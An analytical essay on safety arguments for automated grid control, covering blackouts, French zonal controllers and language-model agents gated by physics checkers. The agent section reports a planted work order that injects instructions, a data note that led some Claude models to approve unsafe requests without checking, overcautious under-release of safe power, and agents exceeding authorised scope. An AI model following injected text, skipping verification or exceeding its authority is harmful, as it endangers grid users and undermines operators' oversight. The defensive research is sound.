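The British relays and the Spanish overvoltage protection were both meant to protect people or equipment near one generator. For one generator, disconnecting was a sensible response, and the grid barely changes when it loses a few megawatts. But if thousands of devices use similar settings and measure the same disturbance, they disconnect together, and nobody has reviewed the combined effect.

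A review of individual schemes can miss this. PRC-012-2 accepted, as a starting point, an older classification from western North America, which treated a scheme as local only if its failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation. Each of the three groups of trips in Spain was below 1,000 MW. The comparison is loose, because that threshold concerns a scheme that fails to act and most of the Spanish devices would not count as remedial action schemes. Still, any test that applies a size threshold to one device at a time can miss their combined effect. An assessor would have to work out how much generation in total could disconnect at a given voltage or frequency, whoever owns it. This also differs from dividing a line's spare capacity among several controllers, because the devices here are not competing for anything.

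Settings that were correct when approved can also fail as homes add rooftop generation. Load shedding works only if disconnecting a feeder reduces the demand on the rest of the grid. A feeder whose homes use 10 MW and whose rooftops produce 3 MW draws 7 MW, so disconnecting it reduces the shortage by 7 MW. If the rooftops produce 12 MW, the feeder exports 2 MW, and disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. POWER reports that the panel wants load-shedding schemes to account for local generation, for instance by not disconnecting a feeder that is exporting.

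These two events are limited evidence against automatic protection. Relays clear faults every day without anyone noticing, and a grid without them would be far more dangerous. No single remedy suits both events either. More stored energy in rotating machines would have slowed the fall in frequency in Britain, but in the panel's simulations for Spain, even much more of it would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. The events do weaken any safety case that relies only on each device passing its own test.

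The panel's proposals include checking protection settings against the needs of the whole system and investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. The second seems especially useful because EPRI says overvoltage protection had often disconnected generation and demand in Spain before the blackout, so operating records already contained warnings. But the recommendations are voluntary, and many of the settings belong to companies that lose little when those settings cause the grid to fail.

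### Recalculating the settings

Software can update settings when they go out of date. Engineers have worked on this approach, called adaptive protection, since the 1980s. In its simplest form, a relay stores several groups of settings and switches between them, for example when a line is out for maintenance. People can review each group in advance, so the safety case needs only one further claim, that the relay selects the right group.

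More ambitious systems calculate new settings from a model of the grid as it is now. The need for this grows as inverters replace rotating generators. During a fault, rotating generators can supply several times their normal current, while many inverters supply only slightly more than normal. Suppose the highest ordinary current on a line is 400 amperes and the weakest fault produces 900. A relay set at 600 will trip only for the fault. If a nearby generator closes and the weakest fault now produces 550 amperes, the relay won't trip, but a program could lower the setting to 475. If the weakest fault produced only 380 amperes, no setting would work, and the line would need a different kind of protection. The program should then report that no setting works instead of choosing the least bad one.

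Because the program calculates the settings instead of individual engineers, they all depend on one model. If the model wrongly shows a line as open, the program can give every relay in the area a wrong but consistent setting, and a check that uses the same model will pass them all. The safety case therefore needs an independent comparison with real measurements, along with upper and lower limits that the program cannot change. It also needs a safe set of settings to return to, which is difficult to choose because there may be no single set that suits every condition of the grid.

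Installing the new settings is also hazardous. In the earlier example, relay A must wait 0.3 seconds longer than relay B. Suppose B's delay is to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and A's from 0.5 to 0.9. If B changes first and the data link then fails, A is still set to 0.5 seconds and trips before B. If A changes first, B still trips before A, although a fault that B misses lasts longer. The program must therefore prove that each intermediate combination of settings is acceptable, as well as the final one.

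PRC-012-2 was clearly not written for thresholds that are recalculated every hour. It requires a new review when a scheme's logic changes, but not when only a threshold changes. In NERC's example, a scheme that switches itself on when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW needs no new review if that level is reduced to 450 MW. This makes sense if an engineer changes the level after a study, but a program that changed it every hour would make almost 44,000 changes between five-yearly evaluations. Adding the program would presumably count as a change of logic, so the coordinator would review it once, but that approval would have to cover every threshold the program might later choose.

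Recalculating the overvoltage settings in Spain would have done little unless the new settings reached equipment that the grid operator did not own. The grid operator and the distribution companies had little control over small rooftop systems. A program can calculate a better setting for these systems in seconds, but somebody still has to install it in each inverter.

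## RTE's zonal controllers on the French grid

In some areas, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, uses software that selects corrective actions and orders them without human approval. This goes further than software that updates relay settings. RTE calls these controllers NAZA, short for *nouveaux automates de zone adaptatifs* (new adaptive zone controllers). Parisot (2025) reports in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* that each one covers about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kV network, which links the main grid to local distribution.

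A NAZA relieves overloaded lines, mainly by ordering wind and solar farms to produce less (curtailment). Automatic curtailment predates NAZAs. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018), by Straub, Olaru and colleagues, some of whom work at RTE, describes simple policies then in use that cut all or half of the generation. The newer controllers calculate how much to cut, and where.

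### Why RTE curtails, and in how many zones

Wind and solar farms rarely all produce at full power, so lines built for their combined peak would be underused most of the time. Since 2019, RTE has planned for a network that cannot always carry everything these farms can produce. When lines would otherwise overload, RTE temporarily stops some of the farms and pays them for the loss, according to its 2025 network plan. *Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, gives RTE's estimate that between 2021 and 2024 the policy made room for 18 GW of new generation and saved about €1.8 billion of investment, while curtailment cost about €15 million a year.

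In a review of its public service contract, RTE (2026) counts 8 NAZA in service at the end of 2023 and 18 a year later. CRE counts 3 at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, perhaps because it defines "in service" differently. CRE has set RTE a target of 50 more between 2025 and 2028, which would bring RTE's count to 68.

Operating results are limited. RTE reports that 0.52% to 0.66% of renewable output was lost to insufficient network capacity in 2024, up from 0.31% in 2023 and above the national objective of 0.3%. These figures cover all such curtailment, whether or not a NAZA ordered it, and they measure lost output rather than safety. A safety case would need data on how often a controller had to act and how often a line tripped anyway.

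### How the controller chooses an order

The method is model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, carries out only the start of the plan and then plans again. In the design by Straub and colleagues, each cycle has four steps:

1. The controller reads the flow on every line in the zone, the charge in any battery and the curtailment already in force.
2. It predicts the flows from a table of sensitivities. A sensitivity is the change in a line's flow, in megawatts, when a site produces one megawatt more. For line *l*, the prediction is F_l = F_l⁰ + Σ s_ln ΔP_n, where F_l⁰ is the measured flow, s_ln the sensitivity to site *n*, and ΔP_n the change in that site's output.
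3. It searches for the cheapest series of orders that keeps every line within its limit, with curtailment costing more than battery use.
4. It sends the first order in the series, discards the rest and starts again with new measurements.

The controller must plan further ahead than its slowest action takes to work. The paper assumes that curtailment takes effect after 45 seconds and a battery after one second. A controller that planned only 30 seconds ahead would never order curtailment, because its predictions would end before curtailment had any effect.

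The paper uses a two-second cycle. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, a 2019 abstract on RTE's plans for three battery zones, gives a five-second cycle. Parisot says only that today's zonal control works in "seconds".

Straub and colleagues simulated a zone in the Auvergne with 22 lines, 11 sites where the controller could curtail generation, and a 30 MW battery at Massiac. Three of the sites had these sensitivities on two of the lines:

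| Line | Massiac | Allan | Brioude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massiac–Brioude | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Massiac–Peyrusse | −0.27 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

When only the line to Brioude was overloaded, the controller charged the battery at full power and curtailed generation at Massiac, where each megawatt had the most effect. When both lines were overloaded, curtailing at Massiac would have made the second line worse, so the controller curtailed at Allan instead. It also charged the battery at 23 MW, which, according to the table, took 8.3 MW off the first line but added 6.2 MW to the second. The controller had to curtail about 13 MW at Allan just to offset that increase. An operator could do this arithmetic for two lines, but could hardly do it for 22 lines every few seconds.

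RTE's operators already redirected power by opening and closing circuit breakers, but in 2018 Straub and colleagues left automating this for future work. Breakers are either open or closed, which makes the optimisation much harder to solve within two seconds, and each switching operation changes the sensitivities. For a safety case, adding breaker switching is a bigger step than adding a battery, because switching alters the model that the controller uses to predict its effect.

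### One minute to remove 15 MW

Suppose a line can carry 100 MW continuously. A fault disconnects a neighbouring line, and the flow rises to 115 MW. The controller can curtail a wind farm with a sensitivity of 0.5, so it needs to cut

15 / 0.5 = 30 MW.

Straub and colleagues give the example of a line that may exceed its rating by 15 MW for one minute before its protection disconnects it.

Curtailment must take effect within 60 seconds of the fault, so if it takes 45 seconds, the controller must send the order within 15. With a five-second cycle, the controller may not measure the new flow until five seconds after the fault, which leaves ten seconds to send the order. If a slow data link increases the delay to 55 seconds, only five seconds remain, and the first measurement may already be too late. With a 60-second delay, even a correct order cannot take effect in time.

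A lost order is worse than a delayed one because the controller may not detect the loss in time to send another. If the only sign is that the flow has not fallen, detection takes about 45 seconds, which is too late for a second order to work. The wind farm therefore has to acknowledge each order within a few seconds, so that the controller can repeat it or use another site.

A battery can give the controller more time to act. The 2019 plan was for 12 MW batteries, each able to charge at that rate for two hours. At the same sensitivity, one battery would reduce the flow on the line by 6 MW almost at once, to 109 MW. If the line could carry 110 MW for five minutes, for example, the controller would have several minutes to make the remaining reduction.

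The sensitivity may also be wrong, for instance because someone has switched a line outside the zone. If the true value is 0.4, cutting 30 MW brings the flow down only to 103 MW. The error shows up in the next measurement, but correcting it takes another 45 seconds, and by then the minute has run out. Cutting 37.5 MW at the start would cover this error but would waste some wind power when the model is right.

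Later designs deal with such errors more systematically. The controller in *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) plans for a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one, and controls the line's temperature directly to avoid unnecessary margins. The controller in *Power Congestion Management of a sub-Transmission Area Power Network* (Hoang, Olaru and colleagues, 2021) allows for both delays and model errors. Both groups tested their designs in simulation.

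No version can remove an overload if the zone has too little generation to curtail. Straub and colleagues could not guarantee that a solution always exists, so their calculation allows the flow to exceed a line's limit but penalizes the excess. The controller therefore always has an order to send, but if only 20 MW can be curtailed, its best order leaves the line at 105 MW. CRE reports that some French areas no longer have enough controllable generation to relieve their lines, because so much of the growth is in small solar installations that the grid companies cannot turn down.

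An aircraft's checker can switch to the fallback before the aircraft leaves the set of recoverable states, but a lightning strike can push a power line out of its own recoverable states instantly. Somebody therefore has to establish before the fault that the controller could handle it.

### Control room, zone and substation

In the architecture that Parisot presents, this job belongs to the control room. Authority is divided by timescale:

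| Layer | Timescale | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Central control room | Days to minutes | Forecast the whole grid, coordinate zones, send set-points, act before a fault |
| Zone controller | Seconds | Follow the set-points and correct overloads |
| Substation protection | Milliseconds | Protect equipment and people as a last resort |

According to the 2019 abstract, the zone controller cannot plan ahead because it has no forecast. A higher-level scheduler therefore performs the N-1 analysis and discharges the battery in advance if it predicts an overload. Parisot's 2025 architecture keeps this division, with forecasts and preventive action in the control room.

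In the example, the scheduler would have to check that at least 30 MW of wind power will be available to cut, or 37.5 MW with the margin. If only 20 MW is expected, operators must reduce the flow beforehand so that a fault raises it to no more than 110 MW on the line. Humans thus decide the conditions under which the zone may rely on its controller, rather than each individual order.

A fast controller can greatly reduce curtailment. Without one, operators would have to curtail 30 MW whenever a fault *could* overload the line. If that were the case for 500 hours a year, they would lose 15,000 MWh. With a controller that curtails only after a fault occurs, for two hours a year, they would lose 60 MWh. But the grid then depends on the controller, as it does on a remedial action scheme.

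### The safety argument, published and inferred

RTE does not appear to have published a safety case for NAZA. The one below is a reconstruction, and much of it is inference.

| Claim | Published | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty controller can do only limited harm | The design papers restrict it to curtailment and battery orders within fixed bounds | A separate checker rejects any other order |
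| The zone can cope with any single fault | A central layer forecasts and acts in advance | That layer counts only what the controller can deliver in time |
| Operators can supervise the controller | It has a display in the control room | They can suspend or override it |
| The zone stays safe if the data link fails | Simulations include fixed delays | The control room notices and curtails in advance instead |
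| Equipment and people stay safe if everything else fails | Substation protection is a separate layer | It shares no measurements or software with the controller |

The last claim is weaker than it sounds because protection saves an overloaded line by disconnecting it, which can start a cascade, as Straub and colleagues warn. Unlike a railway interlocking, which keeps trains apart when it refuses a route, a relay that opens an overloaded line causes the event that the two layers above it were supposed to prevent.

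The maximum harm depends on how many zones fail together. Suppose each controller can curtail 100 MW, and a faulty software update makes them all do so needlessly. The grid would lose 1,800 MW with 18 zones and 6,800 MW with 68. The larger loss is more than twice the sudden loss of 3,000 MW for which continental Europe holds its fastest reserves. RTE could reduce this risk by updating a few zones at a time, and a safety case should probably require such staged updates.

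Human supervision will also be stretched, because three operations centres are replacing seven regional control rooms, according to RTE's annual safety report, *Bilan sûreté 2024*. If 68 zones were shared equally, each centre would supervise about 23. Operators cannot usefully judge an order that a controller must send within 15 seconds, but they may notice that a zone has behaved oddly for ten minutes and suspend its controller.

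The central layer can fail too. RTE recorded 23 significant events involving control tools and communications in 2024, up from about ten a year since 2021. Nine were connected with changes to the tools for studying the network. RTE doesn't link any of them to NAZA, and most were minor. They matter here because the argument relies on network studies to establish, before a fault, that a zone can cope with it.

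Falling back on advance curtailment seems a sound response to a broken data link. If operators need ten minutes to notice the break and reduce the flow, and a dangerous fault happens once a year, the chance of one during those ten minutes is about 1 in 50,000. This estimate assumes that the broken link and the fault are independent, but a storm can bring down a power line and a telecoms mast in the same minute.

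### Testing the controller with a broken link

The published simulations test the control method more than the installed system. In the 2018 study, every order arrived with its expected delay. Straub and colleagues list several uncertainties they did not account for, including measurement errors and unknown switching outside the zone. When they let generation vary, some curtailment orders were too small 45 seconds later, and the battery had to make up the difference. RTE may well have tested how the controllers handle lost messages before putting them into service, but the published results do not include such tests.

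Distributed ReStart, a British project led by the national system operator, offers a useful comparison. It studied how to restart a dead local grid from small generators, with an automatic controller balancing supply and demand. At the National HVDC Centre, engineers connected a prototype controller to a real-time simulation of a Scottish network. In this method, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real controller receives simulated grid signals, so engineers can delay or drop messages or send false readings without risk to customers. The project also ran live trials in which generators re-energised parts of the real network.

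The same kind of test would suit a NAZA. Engineers could break the link just before the fault, just after the controller sends its order and just before the wind farm acknowledges it, and check each time whether the flow falls within the minute. They could repeat the test with the wrong sensitivities and with too little wind generation to cut. The case for such tests is if anything stronger in France, because a NAZA that fails can cut off people who still have power, while a restart controller works on a network whose customers have already lost it.

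RTE has operating experience with its zonal controllers, starting with a trial phase. If it added zones at a steady rate, the controllers had accumulated about 18 zone-years by the end of 2024. By the rule of three, even a record with no serious failures would be compatible with a rate of one every six years in each zone, or about eleven a year across 68 zones. The true rate is probably much lower, but for now the evidence for that has to come from tests and analysis.

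## AI agents behind a physics check

RTE's zonal controllers choose their orders by solving an optimisation problem that engineers can read in full. Researchers now propose using language-model agents as controllers, which are much less predictable. In such an agent, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads a request, chooses a next step and calls other software to carry it out. These agents are attractive because, unlike an optimiser, they can use text such as alarm messages, outage requests and operating procedures, which contains much of what a control room needs to know.

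Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so designs for the grid usually leave the calculations to conventional software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one such design, in which the agent works out which calculation a request needs, passes it to a power-flow solver and explains the result.

An agent that can also act needs a further safeguard. The agent proposes an action, and a deterministic network model (one that always gives the same output for the same input) predicts the effect. A checker releases the action only if the predicted state is within limits. This is the Simplex idea from aviation, with a language model as the unverified controller. However, the checker blocks an action instead of switching to a second controller, as Simplex does.

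### The release rule in TwinGridShield

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes and tests such a checker. The agent has no direct access to grid equipment and can submit only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one place, or do nothing. The checker first confirms that the command is well formed, for instance that the line exists. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid's estimated state and calculates the new flows.

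Let x be the estimated state, a the proposed action, f̂(x, a) the state that the model predicts afterwards, and S the set of states within all the limits. The rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0.

The checker releases the command only if G is 1. A state belongs to S if the network has not split into separate parts, every line is within its rating, every generator is within its range, and the disconnected load is within set limits. If a command fails the check, the grid stays as it is, and the checker sends a list of the violated limits to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

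Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is well formed, and the agent may not recognise the trick, because genuine and planted instructions both reach it as text. The checker calculates the effect of opening the line without using the work order. It refuses the command because the flow would move to other lines and overload one of them.

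The guarantee is that no released command takes the grid out of S. It depends on three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through the checker.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the checker has released.
3. The model exactly predicts the quantities that define S.

The proof takes one line, since the checker releases a command only if the predicted state is in S, and under the third assumption the predicted state is the real state. Engineers can enforce the first two assumptions with access controls and test them, but the third is never exactly true of a real grid.

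Even with a perfect model, S omits voltage, reactive power and N-1 security. Rafy uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation that covers only active power, so it would not have shown the rising voltage in Spain in 2025. Without N-1 security in S, the checker would release a command that kept every line within its rating but left the grid unable to survive the loss of a line.

The rule also works badly in an emergency. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW is carrying 115 MW, and the best available command would reduce that to 105 MW. The resulting state would still be outside S, so the checker blocks the command and leaves the line at 115 MW. A checker for emergencies would need a different rule, perhaps one that allows any action that doesn't worsen an existing violation or create a new one.

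### No unsafe releases in 500 trials

Rafy tested the checker on a standard 14-node network with 20 lines, under 1,000 randomly varied conditions. Half of the trials simulated an attack on the agent. A random generator proposed the actions in place of a language model, and Rafy set it to pick an unsafe action with probability 0.84 in the attack trials and 0.06 in the others. It proposed 421 unsafe actions in the 500 attack trials, but that number reflects the chosen probability and doesn't measure how easily someone could trick a real agent.

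A check of only the command's form let all 421 through. A filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through, refused no safe action, and took less than half a millisecond in at least 95% of cases.

Using a random generator is reasonable here, because the guarantee does not depend on where a proposal comes from. The scoring is weak, because the same network model, with the same state and ratings, labelled the actions as unsafe and then checked them. Only a programming error could have produced a different result, as Rafy acknowledges. In the claim tree for the feeder, the result supports claim 1a, that the checker blocks any action it predicts will break a limit, but is not evidence for claim 1b, that the prediction is close to reality.

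A second experiment gives the checker a wrong picture of the grid and counts the share of truly unsafe actions that it accepts:

| Size of the error | Loads up to this much higher or lower than modelled | True line ratings this much lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Some modelled loads are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out, but the modelled ratings are all too high. If the model rates a line at 100 MW but it can carry only 80 MW, the checker will approve an action that loads it to 90 MW. This can happen on a hot, still day, which lowers the true ratings across a whole region at once. A checker that used only 80% of each modelled rating would catch every case in the last column, but it would also reject many harmless actions when the ratings were right.

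### When the agent and the checker share a mistake

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for a common-cause failure in which the common cause is wrong information. The agent and the checker usually work from the same state estimate and network records. If these are wrong, the agent proposes a harmful action, the checker approves it, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

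Suppose the checker receives a request for a solar plant to export more power. Voltage is expressed as a multiple of its nominal value, and the upper limit is 1.05. The state estimate puts the voltage near the plant at 1.030, and the model predicts that the extra power will raise it by 0.015 to 1.045, so the checker approves the request. But a customer's meter on the same street reads 1.040. The same predicted rise would bring that voltage to 1.055, so the checker should have rejected the request.

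A second agent would not help if it also started from the estimate of 1.030. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (Zhang, 2025) introduced Grid-Agent, an earlier design with a validation agent that tries out actions in a sandbox, but a sandbox built from the same estimate contains the same error. A human approver who saw only 1.045 would probably accept the request too.

To measure the problem, Xia simulated a standard 123-node feeder with 26 solar plants, using one model for the true grid and another for the operator's estimate of it. Xia judged safety only against the true grid, a separation that the 14-node test lacked. The 1,654 cases were requests to export more power from plants that the operator had curtailed. Safe requests would have raised the feeder's highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065. All were close to the limit, so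 the percentages describe difficult decisions rather than a typical day.

The ordinary check combined a full power-flow model with standard statistical tests for bad measurements. With genuine data, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones. With false telemetry from the solar plants, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia points out that solar plants' telemetry often travels through vendors' cloud platforms, and cites a 2025 report of 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three large vendors.

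Widening the safety margin worked poorly. Lowering the limit by 0.5% still let through 71% of the unsafe requests and rejected about half of the safe ones. Lowering it by 1% let through 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected all of the safe ones.

### A check with independent meters

Xia's alternative adds two steps to the ordinary check. First, the checker reads the smart meters, which report through a separate channel, of four customers at points where the model predicts the largest rise. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and checks that every total is within the limit. Second, it applies a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the measured change with the predicted one. If any test fails, the request goes to a human operator.

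With false telemetry, this check approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests, and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. But it also refused 22% of the safe requests when the telemetry was accurate.

Both figures depend largely on the accuracy of the meters. If a meter reads e above the true voltage, and the predicted rise is wrong by at most η, then a request that passes leaves the true voltage at that meter no higher than

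1.05 − e + η.

For a meter that reads 0.003 too low (e = −0.003) and a prediction error of 0.001, this is 1.054, however false the other data are. If the meter reads 0.003 too high, the checker wrongly refuses a request that would end at 1.048, because it appears to end at 1.051. The meter test alone refused 56% of the safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. Xia therefore suggests using this test only for requests close to the limit.

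Reading more meters makes the checker approve fewer unsafe requests but refuse more safe ones, just as adding obstacle detectors to a train makes it miss fewer obstacles but stop unnecessarily more often. With one meter, the checker approved 19% of unsafe requests and refused 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and refused 37% of safe ones. More accurate meters reduce both error rates.

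Feeding the extra readings into the state estimate worked less well than having the checker use them directly. With both methods calibrated to refuse the same share of safe requests, the checker let through 32% of the unsafe ones when it used the improved estimate, compared with 8% when it used the readings directly. The estimator weighs the four readings against a large amount of false telemetry, so they typically corrected only 16% of the error. In the example above, that would move the estimate from 1.030 to 1.0316. Adding the rise gives 1.0466, and the request still passes. Giving the solar plants' telemetry very little weight removed most of this disadvantage, but an operator can do that only if they know in advance which data to distrust.

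The check was also not fully independent of the plants, because it used their own telemetry to predict the rise. As a result, the original version approved 87% of the unsafe requests when Xia let the attacker tailor the false data to each method. After Xia changed the prediction to start from the operator's export limits, the check approved 20%. The improved estimate, with the same correction, approved 78%. An assessor should therefore trace every input to a checker back to its source, including the inputs to its predictions.

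Reading the meters on demand takes minutes. That is acceptable when deciding whether a curtailed solar plant can produce more, because a delay or refusal loses only some energy. It would not work for the overloaded line in the RTE example, where the controller has one minute to act and doing nothing is dangerous.

### Mistakes in the records

Nobody has to attack a grid for its data to be wrong. Most feeders have three live conductors, or phases, and a house or small solar plant often connects to only one of them. Distribution companies' records of these connections, and of much else, are often wrong. Xia put single errors into the operator's records and counted the unsafe requests that passed:

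| Error in the records | Ordinary check | With meters and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| A solar plant on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| A side line with the wrong impedance (its opposition to current) | 24% | 10% |
| An inverter's voltage control switched off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| A voltage regulator recorded one step too low | 14% | 1% |

The statistical tests caught larger mistakes, such as records that showed a section of the feeder connected in the wrong place. In that case, no request, safe or unsafe, could pass until somebody corrected the records.

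Errors in the recorded phase are the hardest to catch because they can also affect which independent meters the checker reads. If a plant is on phase B but the records put it on phase A, the model predicts a rise on A, and the checker may read only meters on A, where little will change. The records of which phase each meter is on can also be wrong. The trial step can reveal the error because it measures a real change, but after a quarter of the request the discrepancy was often too small to distinguish from meter noise. These errors seem a bigger problem for a safety case than the attacks, because they can occur without an attacker and correcting them means surveying thousands of connections.

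### Agents that can choose whether to check

Xia also tested real language models as the agent, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could see where each piece of data came from and could read the smart meters, but were not required to. When the telemetry was false, a simple script that trusted the state estimate carried out every unsafe request. The three models received 174 such requests in total and caused no violations. They usually compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, then reduced the request, refused it or referred it to an operator.

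Because of this caution, the models released only 68% to 76% of the power that the plants had requested in safe cases with honest data. A note in the data stating that verification was unnecessary could also weaken the caution. Given that note, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Putting the independent check outside the agents, where they could not skip it, prevented all three violations.

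In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. In one version they could choose whether to use it, and in the other the simulated grid carried out only actions that had passed it. When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the check was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14. Chance could easily explain these differences. Apart from one small excess during a trial step, every violation came from an action that the check had approved, usually because of a wrong phase in the records.

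So once an agent checks reliably, the quality of the check limits safety. A safety case should still use the compulsory version. A script that never used the tool caused 72 violations when the tool was optional and none when it was compulsory, although the script then released no power either. AI developers also disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authorised scope, so a safety claim cannot rest on an agent's own restraint.

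The experiment is small, with 50 cases per condition, and uses models from a single company. The attacker did not adapt the false data to the agents' behavior.

### Keeping the operator's approval

Other designers keep a person in charge of each action. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) connects a language model to a simulation of the Greek transmission network that uses operating measurements. A software layer between the two enforces four rules: the agent can use only listed tools, can take only a limited number of steps, needs an operator's approval for any action with side effects, and must take every number it reports from the network software. Each approval is valid once, for one action with exactly the stated settings.

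The rules held in all 1,416 test runs, with four language models. Without the layer, the model carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval, and only 39% of its answers contained numbers that the calculations supported.

This is strong evidence that the layer enforces its rules, but the rules concern procedure and not the state of the grid. In the solar example, they ensure that the voltage figure of 1.045 comes from the network model and that a person accepts the action before it happens, but not that the figure is correct. Per-action approval adds protection against a shared-evidence failure only if the approver has another source of information and time to consult it.

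### From simulation to working grids

Both TwinGridShield and Xia's check exist only in simulation. Xia used a single feeder at fixed moments, and Rafy assigned artificial line ratings because the standard test network has no suitable ones. Neither study measures how often risky requests or corrupt data occur on a working grid, so their percentages cannot be converted into violations per year. The 2026 review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* finds that across power-system agents, too, most of the support for safety comes from tests instead of formal assurance, and that the robustness tests are narrow.

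No public account appears to describe a language-model agent that changes a working grid without human approval. The systems now in control rooms advise people. State Grid Jiaxing, a Chinese power company, has tried an AI "virtual dispatcher" in the city of Pinghu that raises alerts, makes calls and prepares work tickets. One of the company's dispatchers said it cut the time needed to find information by 30% (China Daily, 2025). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a pilot at California's grid operator that points staff to the relevant passages in hundreds of operating procedures.

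Work on more capable agents is still at the research stage. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced a facility for testing agents in power systems (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*). It also funded an EPRI project on agents for distribution grids, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. In *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), an engineer at a US national laboratory lists some of the obstacles, including confidential grid data that nobody can use for training and extreme conditions missing from a model's training data.

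There is therefore no operating record to support letting such an agent act alone. RTE's zonal controllers have some field experience, but they choose from a much shorter list of actions.

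## Many controllers sharing one grid's limits

The checks in the previous section test one command at a time. Commands that each pass can still break a limit together, as in the earlier example of two controllers on one line. This is a composition problem, in which individually safe parts can form an unsafe whole.

Suppose the line has room for another 10 MW and two controllers each add 8 MW, putting it 6 MW over its limit. A more accurate network model would not have helped either checker, because each lacked information about what the other controller was about to do.

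The controllers could wait until the overload shows up in the measurements and then correct it, but both may correct all of it. If each cuts 6 MW, the extra flow falls from 16 MW to 4 MW, which leaves 6 MW of room. Both then add 6 MW, and the line is overloaded again. In general, if N controllers each correct a fraction k of an error e at the same moment, the remaining error is

e(1 − Nk).

The error shrinks only if Nk is between 0 and 2. With k at one half, two controllers remove the error exactly. With three, the error overshoots zero but settles, with four it swings back and forth indefinitely, and with five each swing is larger than the last. So a setting that works today can become unsafe when somebody connects another controller, and the owners of the existing ones may not know about it.

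### Dividing the room in advance

The simplest remedy is to give each controller 5 MW and have its checker enforce that share. No combination of actions can then overload the line. The drawback is unused capacity. If one controller needs 8 MW and the other 1 MW, the line could carry the full 9 MW, but the shares allow only 6 MW. With ten controllers, each gets 1 MW, however little the other nine are using.

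A shared register could instead grant capacity to whichever controller asks first, as a railway interlocking locks a route for one train. This wastes less capacity, but every controller depends on the register and must wait for it to respond. Aircraft avoid a central register by exchanging messages directly, but their protocol handles one encounter at a time between a few aircraft, whereas a single street may have dozens of solar inverters.

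A network company could also allocate more capacity than it has, on the assumption that few customers will use their full share at once. This works quite well for kettles but badly for solar panels, because the sun shines on all of them at the same time.

### Export limits for Australian rooftops

Australian distribution companies divide the grid's available capacity among homes, typically every five to 30 minutes. Each home receives a limit on how much power it may export, called a dynamic operating envelope. Within that limit, the household or its software controls how much it exports.

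To set the limits, the company forecasts the power use and uncontrolled solar generation of the homes on a street. It uses a network model to find how much more the street could export before a voltage or a transformer reached its limit, and divides that amount among the participating homes. It sends each home's limit over the internet to the inverter or a small gateway, which keeps the export at the connection point below that limit.

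Suppose a street's transformer can carry 50 kW back towards the main grid and 20 homes have solar panels. At noon on a mild spring day, the other homes use 10 kW, so the solar homes can export 60 kW in total, or 3 kW each. On a hot afternoon, the other homes use 150 kW for air conditioning, so each solar home can export 10 kW. A fixed limit would have to suit the spring day, so each solar home would be held to 3 kW all year.

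Voltage makes the division harder, because a home exporting power at the far end of a line raises the voltage there much more than a home near the transformer does. Suppose the voltage at the far end can rise by another 10 volts. Each kilowatt exported raises it by 0.5 volts if it comes from the near home and by 2 volts if it comes from the far home. Equal limits would be 4 kW each, or 8 kW in total. If the near home gets 10 kW instead, the far home can have 2.5 kW, and the total is 12.5 kW. The second division wastes less solar power but lets the far household export less because of where it lives, so choosing between the two requires a judgment about fairness as well as a calculation.

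In South Australia, SA Power Networks offers flexible export limits of 1.5 to 10 kW per phase, and an inverter that loses its connection falls back to 1.5 kW. On the example street, 20 homes would then export only 30 kW, which is safe for the local network even in spring. The fallback is less obviously safe for the wider grid. If an internet provider fails while 100,000 homes are exporting 5 kW each, and they all drop to 1.5 kW at once, the grid loses 350 MW. A gradual or staggered reduction would help.

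Enforcement is weaker than for the controllers in earlier sections. The customer owns the inverter, so the company relies on it to follow the limit and may learn only later, from the meter, that it didn't. If four of the 20 homes ignored the spring limit and exported 8 kW each, the transformer would carry 70 kW instead of 50 kW. A safety case for envelopes therefore needs to include the measured share of homes that comply and a margin for the rest.

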